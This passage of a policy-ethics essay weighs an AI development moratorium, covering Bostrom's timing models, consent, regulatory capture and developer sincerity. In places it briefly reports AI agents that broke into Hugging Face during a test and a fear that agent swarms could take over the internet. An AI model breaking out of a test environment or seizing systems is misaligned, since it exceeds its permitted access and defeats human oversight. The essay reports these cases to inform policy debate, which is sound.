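| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 69% |
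| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

The longest waits come when the danger is high and safety work progresses fairly slowly, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and waiting is nearly pointless if it is very slow. As the last column shows, if safety work removes 10% of the danger each year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still nearly one in five.

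Bostrom then varies the assumptions for a case in which the danger starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. If extra years are worth less to someone who already has many, the best wait is about 13 months.

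Bostrom's most elaborate models divide the wait into stages. Until someone builds a system with human-level general intelligence, safety researchers have to work on weaker ones. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with their work, so he expects a few months of very fast progress on safety, then a year of slower progress, and eventually very little.

Suppose that the danger is 50% today, the system is five years away, and safety work removes 5% of the remaining danger each year until then. When the system arrives, the danger is about 39%. If developers then pause before launching it, the danger falls to 27% in the first 3.6 months and to 20% over the following year. Progress then drops back to 5% a year, which is too slow to justify more deaths from waiting, so the best pause lasts about 1.3 years. If people could also choose how fast to build the system, the best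 plan under the same model would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. The danger at launch would then be about 26% instead of 20%.

Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Someone who agrees would oppose a moratorium now but might support a short one later.

He writes that his analysis supports no particular policy, since nobody controls when superintelligence arrives and attempts to change the timing have other effects. He does not conclude that governments should race to build it. The analysis also leaves out future generations, whose interests he stressed in earlier work. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk, he told a critic that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". In the working paper, he calls it clear that superintelligence reasonably soon would raise life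 expectancy, but he softened this to plausible in the forum version.

### The price of a year

By a rougher calculation than Bostrom's, a year's delay breaks even for people now alive if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay loses 60 million lives. A catastrophe would kill all 8 billion, so lowering its chance by 0.75 points saves the same number on average.

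If there is a 20% chance that the launch would have killed everyone anyway, the delay loses only 80% as many lives, and it has to lower the risk of extinction by only 0.6 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. The calculation also counts lives rather than years of life or their quality, and it assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death, including those from accidents and wars. It ignores future generations, other disasters that might happen during the wait, and the costs of enforcement. It also assumes that people would use the year to make AI safer, without which the delay would save no one unless it let governments prepare in other ways.

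This break-even point is much lower than the one in Bostrom's formula. He spreads deaths evenly over time, so a life expectancy of 40 years means that 2.5% of people die each year. That would be 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. The population is fairly young, and most of its deaths will come decades from now. His simplification hardly affects the choice between launching now and never launching, but it greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

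If the formula uses a death rate of 0.75%, and safety work removes 10% of the danger each year, the danger level at which launching becomes better than waiting falls from 19% to about 6%. If the danger starts at 20%, the best wait is then roughly a decade instead of 8 months. It would be a little shorter in practice, because the death rate of people alive today rises as they age. So even someone who cares only about people now alive, and who accepts Bostrom's other assumptions, could support a moratorium of several years.

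A moratorium that left medical research alone would do even less harm. Bostrom considers a treatment, developed without superintelligence, that slows age-related decline by 90%. Most people could then wait 50 years for a safer launch and face a lower risk of death over that time than they now face over ten years. The draft treaty's exemption for medical AI could therefore reduce the harm of a halt, and it might also make a much longer halt worthwhile.

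### Who takes the risk and who agreed to it

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says he admires Bostrom's earlier work but was appalled by this paper. He objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, although Bostrom helped persuade many people that they matter enormously. Häggström rejects the defence that the paper only explores one outlook, because he thinks a scholar is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if the analysis he has put off might come too late.

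Counting future people changes the answer completely. If extinction also prevents the lives of everyone who would have been born, a tiny reduction in the danger can outweigh a year of deaths. Some people find this just as hard to accept, because there are so many possible descendants that the living hardly count. Barnett points out that people seldom consider effects over billions of years when they debate anything except AI. But someone can think the end of humanity would be worse than eight billion separate deaths without giving possible people equal weight. A reader on LessWrong noted that if earlier generations had followed Bostrom's reasoning, they would have staked everything on slim hopes of immortality, and we might not be here.

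The gains and losses also fall unevenly, which the averages don't show. In a rich country, roughly one 80-year-old in twenty dies within a year, compared with fewer than one ten-year-old in 5,000. A year's delay is therefore a serious risk for the 80-year-old but almost none for the child, who would lose far more ordinary years of life if a launch failed. Bostrom recognises this conflict and thinks that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. He also thinks that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the ideal delay. This assumes that the poor would get the new treatments, though they often don't get existing medicines.

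Bostrom says in a footnote that the chance of catastrophe can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. The simple model would then support a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would call that monstrous, yet it is arguably better than a 96% chance of killing everybody, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. A defender might answer that killing people outright is worse than allowing a risky technology, and that a shared gamble at least treats everyone alike. Both are good answers, but they rely on moral considerations outside the model, so the model alone can't justify the gamble.

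Consent is also missing here, whereas a surgeon asks the patient first. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a total ban, which even he finds excessive, but that developers should at least have the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". He doubts they would get it, because he suspects most people would think it mad to accept a real chance of being killed in 2030 in return for a chance of living to 1,000.

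Bostrom replied to a similar complaint on LessWrong that a patient can decide for herself and still want someone to work out the odds. This is a fair defence of calculating the odds, but it means that a company could not use the result as permission to launch. A ban also has trouble meeting the requirement of consent, because a dying woman who would happily take the risk has not agreed to let other people's fears decide for her. Nobody can launch a superintelligence for only some people, so one group will have to live with the other's choice.

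### Withholding a cure

Suppose the government bans an AI project that would have led to a cure for a cancer, and a woman dies of that cancer. Has the government harmed her, or only failed to help her? People usually demand a much stronger reason for harming someone than for failing to help. A factory that releases a carcinogen harms the people who fall ill from it, but an agency that rejects a grant application has not killed the patients the research might have saved.

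Opponents of a halt compare the government to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. The gunman plainly harms the patient, and it would be absurd for him to say that the patient had merely missed a benefit. Supporters could instead compare it to a government that forces a scientist to retire a year before she would have discovered a cure. That government wrongs the scientist, but the people her cure would have helped had no claim on a discovery she hadn't made.

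The difference between these comparisons seems to be whether the help was already on its way to a particular person entitled to it. On that test, a government that shut down a working AI system in the middle of people's treatment would resemble the gunman. A government that banned the training of a future system would be closer to the one that retired the scientist, particularly if nobody knew whether the system would cure anything. Force cannot be the difference, because both governments use it. Nor is force necessary for harm, since a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms her patient without threatening anyone.

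The government's reason for a halt also matters. If a surgeon could save a patient only by a procedure that might start a deadly epidemic, the police could stop the surgeon to protect everyone else without treating the patient unjustly, even though the patient would die. The strength of this defence depends on the evidence that the procedure could start an epidemic.

The deaths still matter. Medicines regulators make companies test drugs for years, and some patients die waiting. Few people accuse the regulators of killing them, but a regulator who ignored those deaths when deciding how much testing to require would be doing the job badly. An opponent of a halt who argues from consequences needs to show only that such deaths count. The distinction between harming and failing to help may let a government accept somewhat more deaths from delay, but it doesn't let the government ignore them.

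### Work that moves elsewhere

The argument so far includes the assumption that a pause lowers the danger. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do damage beyond the delay itself. Several would make a catastrophe more likely.

Developers might move to a country with weaker rules, continue in secret, or work for an army that the law exempts. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports restraint in principle but worries about giving up ground to authoritarian states. He works at Anthropic but writes only for himself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the same concern. Lifland (2026) quotes Amodei and disagrees with him in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

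Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can slow down without falling behind China. Its real advantage, he writes, is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI systems do more of the research themselves, a country with more chips can run more of these systems and more experiments at once. A brief slowdown would leave that advantage intact as long as export controls kept working. But chips that sit idle for a decade produce no research, so his argument supports a slower pace much better than it supports an indefinite American ban.

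Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks making the danger very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

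Displacement is therefore a strong objection to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently bind one country, and a weaker one to the draft treaty, which would also bind China. But Bostrom points out that if every country enforces the same prohibition, no one can restart the work elsewhere once the prohibition is no longer needed. He finds a pause by a single leading company more attractive, since it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. He adds that such a pause would be short at present, because the leaders are at most a few months ahead.

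### Progress that jumps when the pause ends

Engineers could keep improving chips while a moratorium stopped developers from using them for large training runs. When the moratorium ended, developers might immediately train much larger models, and society would go through several years of change in a few months. People in the field call this a hardware overhang.

Suppose the computing power that a given sum buys grows by 40% a year during a five-year halt. By the end, developers could afford 1.4⁵, or about 5, times as much compute. If researchers also kept finding better methods at the rate the treaty's drafters assume, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 3 each year, or 3⁵ = 243 over the five years. Together, these changes would be equivalent to having about 1,300 times as much compute.

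Nearly all of that jump comes from better methods, so a moratorium that limits only training runs leaves a much worse overhang than one that also restricts research. Campaigners can reduce the overhang by adopting something like Article VIII, but that article intrudes more on free inquiry than any other part of the treaty. A less intrusive remedy would be to raise the limit on compute in steps, with time to test the new models after each one.

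The overhang may also be smaller than these numbers suggest. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, another LessWrong post, looks for technologies that jumped ahead after a stop and finds none. The discussion below it mentions land speed records as a partial exception, but that burst did not last. A likely explanation is that people who stop using a technology also stop putting effort into it. Chip makers, for instance, would sell fewer AI chips during a ban and might invest less in designing them. History is only moderate evidence, though, because more computing power improves AI more directly than it improves most technologies.

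Other opponents fear that progress would never recover. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause would probably lead to a long AI winter, because recent progress depends on enormous investment and investors are easily frightened. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) finds it hard to believe that people would forget about something so valuable. If superintelligence is as good as its supporters say, later generations will have strong reason to return to it.

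A critic cannot fully hold both the fear that a halt would make investment collapse and the fear that developers would leap ahead as soon as it ended. A collapse in investment would prevent a large stock of chips from building up, and developers could leap ahead on the first day only if their work had largely survived. A slow recovery would suit people who want more time for safety, but it would be bad on Bostrom's person-affecting view, because many people alive today would die before it was complete.

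### Safety research without its subject

Researchers may need advanced systems to learn how to control them. Bostrom places his pause late for this reason, and the blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar case in *Against SURA* (2026). Alexander accepts that a global pause offers the best chance of survival. If that isn't possible, he wants the careful companies to keep their lead and use it at the last moment, when systems on the brink of superintelligence can help them make the next ones safe. A company that stopped alone today would give up that chance.

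In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replies that a company need not stop unconditionally. It could halt its training runs, move the staff to safety work and products, invite other companies to join, and resume training if they refuse. This would preserve most of its position. It also partly answers the worry about losing the systems, because the company would keep every model it has already built. The draft treaty would also let researchers keep studying existing models, about which much is still unknown.

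A late pause has weaknesses too. In Bostrom's models, an AI system can cause a catastrophe only after launch, so developers can keep a nearly superintelligent one in the laboratory for a year and study it safely. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, before any launch. If a much more capable system could do the same, the most dangerous period might begin before the planned pause. A company would also have to recognise the right moment to pause, and then stop when its rivals were closest and the rewards greatest.

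Carlsmith concludes, more modestly, that governments should build the ability to halt AI development now, even if they don't yet use it. Opponents who admit that survival might require a halt, but refuse to prepare for one, are in effect saying "our plan is to die". That is harsh on those who think preparation itself is dangerous, as Carlsmith partly does, since an international body able to stop AI development would hold great power. Grace thinks the harm from too much regulation is minuscule compared with the harm from too little. She is right if the danger of extinction is substantial. For someone who puts that danger at one in a million, the loss of medicines and liberty would easily be the greater harm.

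### Resilience instead of a halt

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform a great deal. But they think people and organisations change slowly, which will limit the pace of both the benefits and the harms. They reject the premise, shared by many supporters and opponents of a halt, that the capability of AI systems decides what happens to society.

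One of their examples is medicine, where clinical trials would still take years even if AI discovered drugs very quickly. An earlier essay by two of them, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, describes a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. If such obstacles persist, Bostrom's assumption that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives is much too optimistic. Delaying AI would then cause fewer deaths in the short run than he assumes, and a government might prevent more of them by speeding up trials than by speeding up AI.

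Kapoor and colleagues would rely on many defences, and making AI systems themselves safe is only one of them. They consider resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. A resilient society can absorb an attack or accident and recover, for example by repairing software quickly, using stored vaccines and running its power grid by hand. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever governments do, so they want protections that work even when a dangerous model is already in the wrong hands. They grant that slowing AI "can buy valuable time", but object to treating it as the main way to keep society safe.

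This approach requires far less coercion than a moratorium, because a government can repair software and store vaccines without threatening any researcher. If it worked well enough, prison terms for training a model would fail the test of proportionality, since a milder measure would be available. It is also worth doing if the fears about AI turn out to be wrong, because vaccines are useful against natural diseases, while a moratorium has no such second use. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens reports the earlier essay's view that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI proves to be an ordinary technology.

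But resilience works only if society survives the harm and can recover. That makes it a good answer to fraud, cyberattacks and most pandemics, but a poor one to a system that could anticipate and defeat every defence. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that such a system could act faster than the world around it allows. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to test for it repeatedly. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. But Kapoor and colleagues also see rapid progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and much of the work of improving AI may be of that kind.

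## Developers who ask the state for the power to slow them

Many of the people who build frontier AI intend to keep training models, but want a public authority that could slow them down or stop a release. Their view carries weight because they know the systems best, but it also invites suspicion because they are asking the state to restrain their competitors while they continue work they call dangerous.

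### What each of them has asked for

Most of these appeals are not calls for a pause, although news reports have tended to describe them that way. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came closest when he offered at Davos to advocate a pause if everyone else joined. He did not ask any government for anything, and DeepMind would have to give up nothing until everyone else had agreed.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, followed on 4 June. By then Claude, the company's model, was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software. Favaro and Clark thought that full recursive self-improvement might come soon and that people could lose control of the result. They wanted the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and promised that Anthropic would help work out how developers could verify that others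 had stopped. With such checks in place, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Anthropic was asking for the means to pause rather than for a pause itself, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described it as urging an industrywide pause.

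The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan that a legislature could enact at once. Under the plan, set out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an independent body would test every model above a certain amount of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, but only for those four dangers and with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei compared the scheme to aircraft certification and added that harsher measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble the material for nuclear weapons.

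His proposed power applies only to release, so a company could lawfully finish a dangerous model and use it in-house. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher quoted in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), pointed out that people inside the company could misuse such a model, or it could leak. She proposed assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company planned to sell them. OpenAI had published a weaker plan eight days before Anthropic's. The outside evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

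The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that 1,134 employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* says that a day later the statement had 1,224 signatories and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They warn that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

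The request is modest. Even a person who opposed any slowdown for the next ten years could sign it, because it asks only for the ability to slow development. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms for a slowdown themselves before the government got involved.

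On 4 September, while AI companies were asking the government to act, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing their work. They made the request in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

A few days later the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for an actual slowdown. One reason he gave was that AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable,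 could take over the whole internet.

His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they can check its training as well as its finished models. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access immediately, but made the other two steps depend on other parties. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis said they agreed on the need for a slower pace.

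Amodei's position on a pause is harder to pin down than his position on testing. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models then were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. In June 2026, his company wrote that the option of a pause would be good and that it expected to use it under the right conditions. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause both undesirable and infeasible, though he promised to stop if he came to think that nobody could build AI safely. It is consistent to want an option that one would not use today, but by calling a pause undesirable without adding "for now", Amodei has made his company's earlier promise to join one less believable.

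### Racing while asking for a rule

A fishing captain may think that his town is catching too many cod. If he alone stays in port, the other boats will catch his share and the cod will disappear anyway. He can fish at full capacity and campaign for a quota that would bind everyone, including him, without contradicting himself. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen put a harder version of the question to people like himself, asking whether someone who favours taxing the rich may keep his own money until the tax arrives.

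In defence of the laboratories, Favaro and Clark wrote that one company could pause immediately but would accomplish much less than a joint pause would, because it would only change which company was leading. In the earlier payoff tables, too, a laboratory can lose by pausing alone and still gain from a rule that makes everyone pause.

American antitrust law gives developers another reason to involve the state. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking that law, and Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this might prevent even a pause for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, and refused to accept the defence that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The state legislators who told the laboratories to agree among themselves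 may therefore have recommended something that federal law forbids. Competitors may generally lobby together for a law, however, even one that restricts them all.

But the captain's defence covers only what competition forces him to do. He can't blame his rivals if he buys a second boat or quietly pays a lobbyist to double the proposed quota. Nor can he say that his restraint would make no difference if he catches half the cod himself. An AI laboratory with a three-month lead can spend two of those months on safety tests and still release first. It can also admit inspectors, publish its test results and support strict laws without falling behind. A company that does none of this is making an excuse when it says that only a global agreement could change its behaviour.

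A leading company also gives its rivals a reason to race, and their racing then becomes its reason to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this objection to Anthropic's "race to the top", its policy of building the best models so that competitors will copy its safety practices. He thinks competitors copy the speed too, and that the safety practices are nowhere near good enough to make up for it.

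A deeper problem with the comparison to fishing is that the captain only depletes a common stock, whereas a laboratory may be exposing other people to a risk of death. We don't usually excuse that on the grounds that someone else would have done it. A hired killer, for example, is still responsible for the murder even if his client would otherwise have hired someone else.

Amodei replies that Anthropic reduces the total danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other companies alone had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If Anthropic's example lowered that to 6% and its own models added 2%, everyone would face a risk of about 8% instead of 10%. People would be safer, but the company would still be imposing a 2% risk that they had never accepted. A fire crew does something similar when it burns a strip of forest to stop a larger fire. We accept this from a crew with public authority,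 but would be much less happy if a neighbour did it based on his own estimate of the risk. So if the company's reasoning is right, it has a strong duty to seek public control of its work. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's presence speeds up everyone else, the other companies' risk could as easily be 12% as 6%, and at 12% the defence would fail because Anthropic would have increased the total danger.

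### Who may ask for coercion

When a chief executive asks for a law against recklessness in his own industry, many people's first reaction is "look who's talking". Cohen examined this response in *Casting the First Stone* (2006), an essay about who may condemn terrorists. He noticed that a person can answer a critic by attacking the critic's right to complain, without denying or defending the act. The critic may have done the same thing, or may share responsibility for the act. Either would leave him badly placed to condemn it, but would not show that the act was acceptable.

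In *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons*, R. Jay Wallace (2010) argued that someone who blames others commits himself to examining his own conduct by the same standard. A hypocrite skips that examination. He exposes others to blame while protecting himself from it, as though his interest in escaping it counted for more than theirs.

Amodei does fairly well by Wallace's standard. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he listed AI companies among the main dangers and admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one. In June he wrote that it wasn't safe to leave AI entirely to companies or to governments, and that both needed checks on their power. The tests he proposes would apply to Anthropic's models. A person who says "stop us all" isn't claiming an exemption, though he would be a hypocrite if he condemned his rivals for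 racing and described his own racing as a sad necessity.

Cohen's point about shared responsibility is a bigger problem for the developer. In another work, *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, Cohen imagines a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that this child will not be returned unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. Both premises are true, and a friend of the family could sensibly give the same advice. It sounds outrageous coming from the kidnapper because he makes the second premise true.

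A laboratory head who predicts that the laboratories will not slow down unless a law makes them is partly describing his own choice, and legislators may ask him to justify it. Each chief executive can truthfully answer that he does not control the others. That answer became weaker on 12 September, when four of them said publicly that they wanted a slower pace. Antitrust law and the difficulty of checking on one another could still keep them from slowing down, but those obstacles are much smaller than a general unwillingness to do so.

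None of this shows whether frontier AI is dangerous. A smoker who warns his daughter that smoking causes cancer is still right. We can ask whether his habit makes him less reliable, though an admission against a person's own interest is usually more believable than other testimony. But Anthropic's interest is unclear. Saying that its product could soon transform the world may well attract investors, and Nolan notes that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, published its June warning while preparing to sell shares to the public. The warning therefore deserves less credit than a clear admission against interest would, and legislators should rely on evidence that outsiders can check.

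Asking for a law also differs from blaming someone. A company that asks for a law doesn't punish anybody, because the legislature decides whether to pass it, and the legislature's authority does not depend on the company's virtue. If a man who regularly drives drunk testifies in favour of a lower alcohol limit, legislators can adopt the limit without approving of him. The moral standing of AI executives is therefore a poor reason to reject the rules they propose.

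The largest developers' role in creating the danger affects what the rules may fairly contain. An academic who has never trained a large model could reasonably resent a licensing law that those developers wrote in response to it. Amodei's compute threshold largely avoids this problem, since few academics would ever reach it. Article VIII of the draft treaty would not, because it applies to ideas.

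### Rules that suit the companies proposing them

Regulatory capture happens when an industry influences its rules so much that they serve the established companies instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of pursuing it by frightening people, and said the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same charge about Amodei's later proposals. It compares them to a drug company designing an approval process too expensive for generic drug makers to complete.

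Regulation can help large companies by burdening their smaller competitors more. Suppose that compulsory tests cost $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of it on them, but a company with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. The large company might benefit from the tests even though it disliked them, because the small one would close.

Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, because they are among its most important customers. He also pointed out that the California law Anthropic had backed exempts businesses with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties. The exemption is a good reply to the arithmetic above. The point about customers is weaker, because a company that sells to start-ups may still want to keep other start-ups from competing with it.

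An exemption by size does not help every rival. A power to "reverse" a release is useless against open-weight models, because anyone can copy their published parameters. A cautious regulator would therefore have to block some open-weight models that it might have let a closed company sell on trial. A neutrally worded rule could still favour companies like Anthropic. Willison reports that Anthropic says it has "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", which is compatible with advocating a test that such models would fail more often. Whether this is unfair depends on whether open release really adds danger, and it clearly does for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody could recall it.

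Other parts of Amodei's position are hard to explain as regulatory capture. Established companies usually want one weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws and protects anyone who complies from being sued. But in passages Mowshowitz quotes from the November essay, Amodei says that states should remain free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the new rules should not shield a company from liability for harm caused by its carelessness.

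How a slowdown works matters more to incumbents than whether one happens. A fixed ceiling on capability hurts the leader, because a company six months behind can keep working until it catches up. A speed limit that slows every company in proportion keeps them in the same order. Amodei prefers a speed limit. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may think, perhaps rightly, that no company would accept anything else. But regulators should notice that the proposal comes from one of the leading companies.

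Still, a law isn't bad just because its supporters are self-interested. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans removed their competition. Judging those bans required looking at drinking and its effects. The bootleggers' support was a reason to read the details carefully, as is AI developers' support for laws that would slow them.

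### Signs of sincerity

Musk is the usual example of insincerity. He signed the open letter of March 2023 after incorporating his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. Critics concluded that he wanted his competitors to stop while he caught up.

The charge is plausible but less damning than it looks. xAI trained nothing more powerful than GPT-4 in 2023, so Musk kept to the letter's terms, though this also means the pause would have held back his rivals but not him. In July 2023 he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but would build it because he thought a pause unrealistic. This defence would be more convincing if he had not just entered the field. But in 2024 he publicly supported a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on large developers, including xAI, while OpenAI opposed it. The governor vetoed the bill.

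Statements are easy to make, so what a company gives up is better evidence of its sincerity than what its leader writes. It also matters whether the company can reverse the sacrifice.

| Action | Cost to the company | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in training after the July 2026 break-in | Time lost to competitors | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's evaluators with employee-like access | Less secrecy about its methods and failures | Anthropic |
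| White House accord of September 2026 | Audits and oversight by the board | Any signatory |
| Backing a law that lets government block releases | Lobbying money now, lost sales later if a model fails | Only lawmakers, once it has passed |

Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause was costly, but it responded to an emergency, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do without one. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators, who had started work by November, is better evidence because no accident of comparable size had forced it. The evaluators' value will depend on whether they can publish criticism and whether Anthropic can dismiss them for it.

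The accord is the weakest item in the table. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed it on 29 September, and that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, all of them voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums it up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A chief executive who wanted more than voluntary measures could have refused to sign, or said that the accord fell short.

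Support for a binding law is the most demanding test of an executive's sincerity, because the law would still apply if he changed his mind. Amodei said that Anthropic would put substantial money behind its proposal on testing. Within weeks of his June essay, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of its GPT-5.6 model and split it into restricted tiers, as Fortune reported. Axios observed that the government could stop a model but had no clear answer to who should decide, on what evidence, or how the public would know that the decision was justified. An executive who asked for independent tests and defined grounds for blocking a model could consistently object to a decision made without them. If he also objected to a block that followed a fair test, we would have reason to think he had never meant what he asked for.

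A company could go further by publishing in advance which test results would make it stop, even if its competitors continued. Anthropic has promised to stop if it comes to believe that safe AI is impossible, but only Anthropic would judge whether that had happened, and a company valued at a trillion dollars would find it very hard to reach that conclusion. A specific threshold measured by outside evaluators would be a much better commitment.

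### Shame instead of law

In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development* (2023), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that the public could restrain the industry through moral stigma rather than wait for companies or legislators to act. If people came to see the development of human-level AI as shameful, investors would withdraw their money, graduates would choose other careers, and researchers would have trouble explaining their work to friends and family. He thought such a backlash could develop much faster than laws and treaties.

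Stigma seems gentler than prison. Nobody has a right to another person's friendship or investment, so refusing either is an ordinary use of freedom, and the researcher remains free to continue. Stigma could also discourage small-scale research that inspectors would never find. It requires no state surveillance and creates no new agency that a tyrant could later control.

Mill would not have been reassured, because he thought that society could oppress people without the law, and that this tyranny "leaves fewer means of escape" than many kinds of political oppression. *On Liberty* allows us to avoid a person we disapprove of, but not to make a show of it or to organise the pressure, as a campaign to make a profession shameful does.

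Stigma punishes researchers without the safeguards of a fair criminal court, where defendants learn the charge, can answer it and appeal, and if convicted serve a sentence with an end. People may treat a junior engineer who studies safety as harshly as the executive who cut the safety budget, and more harshly if her address is easier to find. Nobody sets a maximum penalty, and no official could declare the stigma over if the danger turned out to be small.

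Another problem with stigma is that, like other moral appeals, it mostly deters people who were already cautious, and leaves AI development to those who enjoy defying opinion or live among admirers. It would have little effect on a government project that hides its staff. The law shares some of this weakness, but a limit on chips stops developers just as easily when they don't care what others think of them.

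Moral criticism of AI companies is still legitimate, and a law against AI development would not last long if the public saw nothing wrong with breaking it. Drink-driving laws work partly because most people now think badly of drunk drivers. But stigma is much harder to defend as a complete substitute for law, because those who use it exercise power over other people's lives and answer to nobody for their mistakes.

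Hypocrisy is a more serious objection to stigma than to legislation. A statute binds people whether or not its supporters live up to it, but stigma consists entirely of blame, so people can always question whether those doing the blaming have the standing to do it. Someone who uses an AI system every working day but refuses to shake hands with the engineer who trained it would have to explain why only the engineer should be ashamed.

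## How strong the evidence of danger must be

Legislators have to decide whether the evidence of danger is strong enough to justify a law against AI development, whatever motives people have for wanting one. Nobody has ever lost control of a superintelligence, so legislators can't estimate the risk from past cases.

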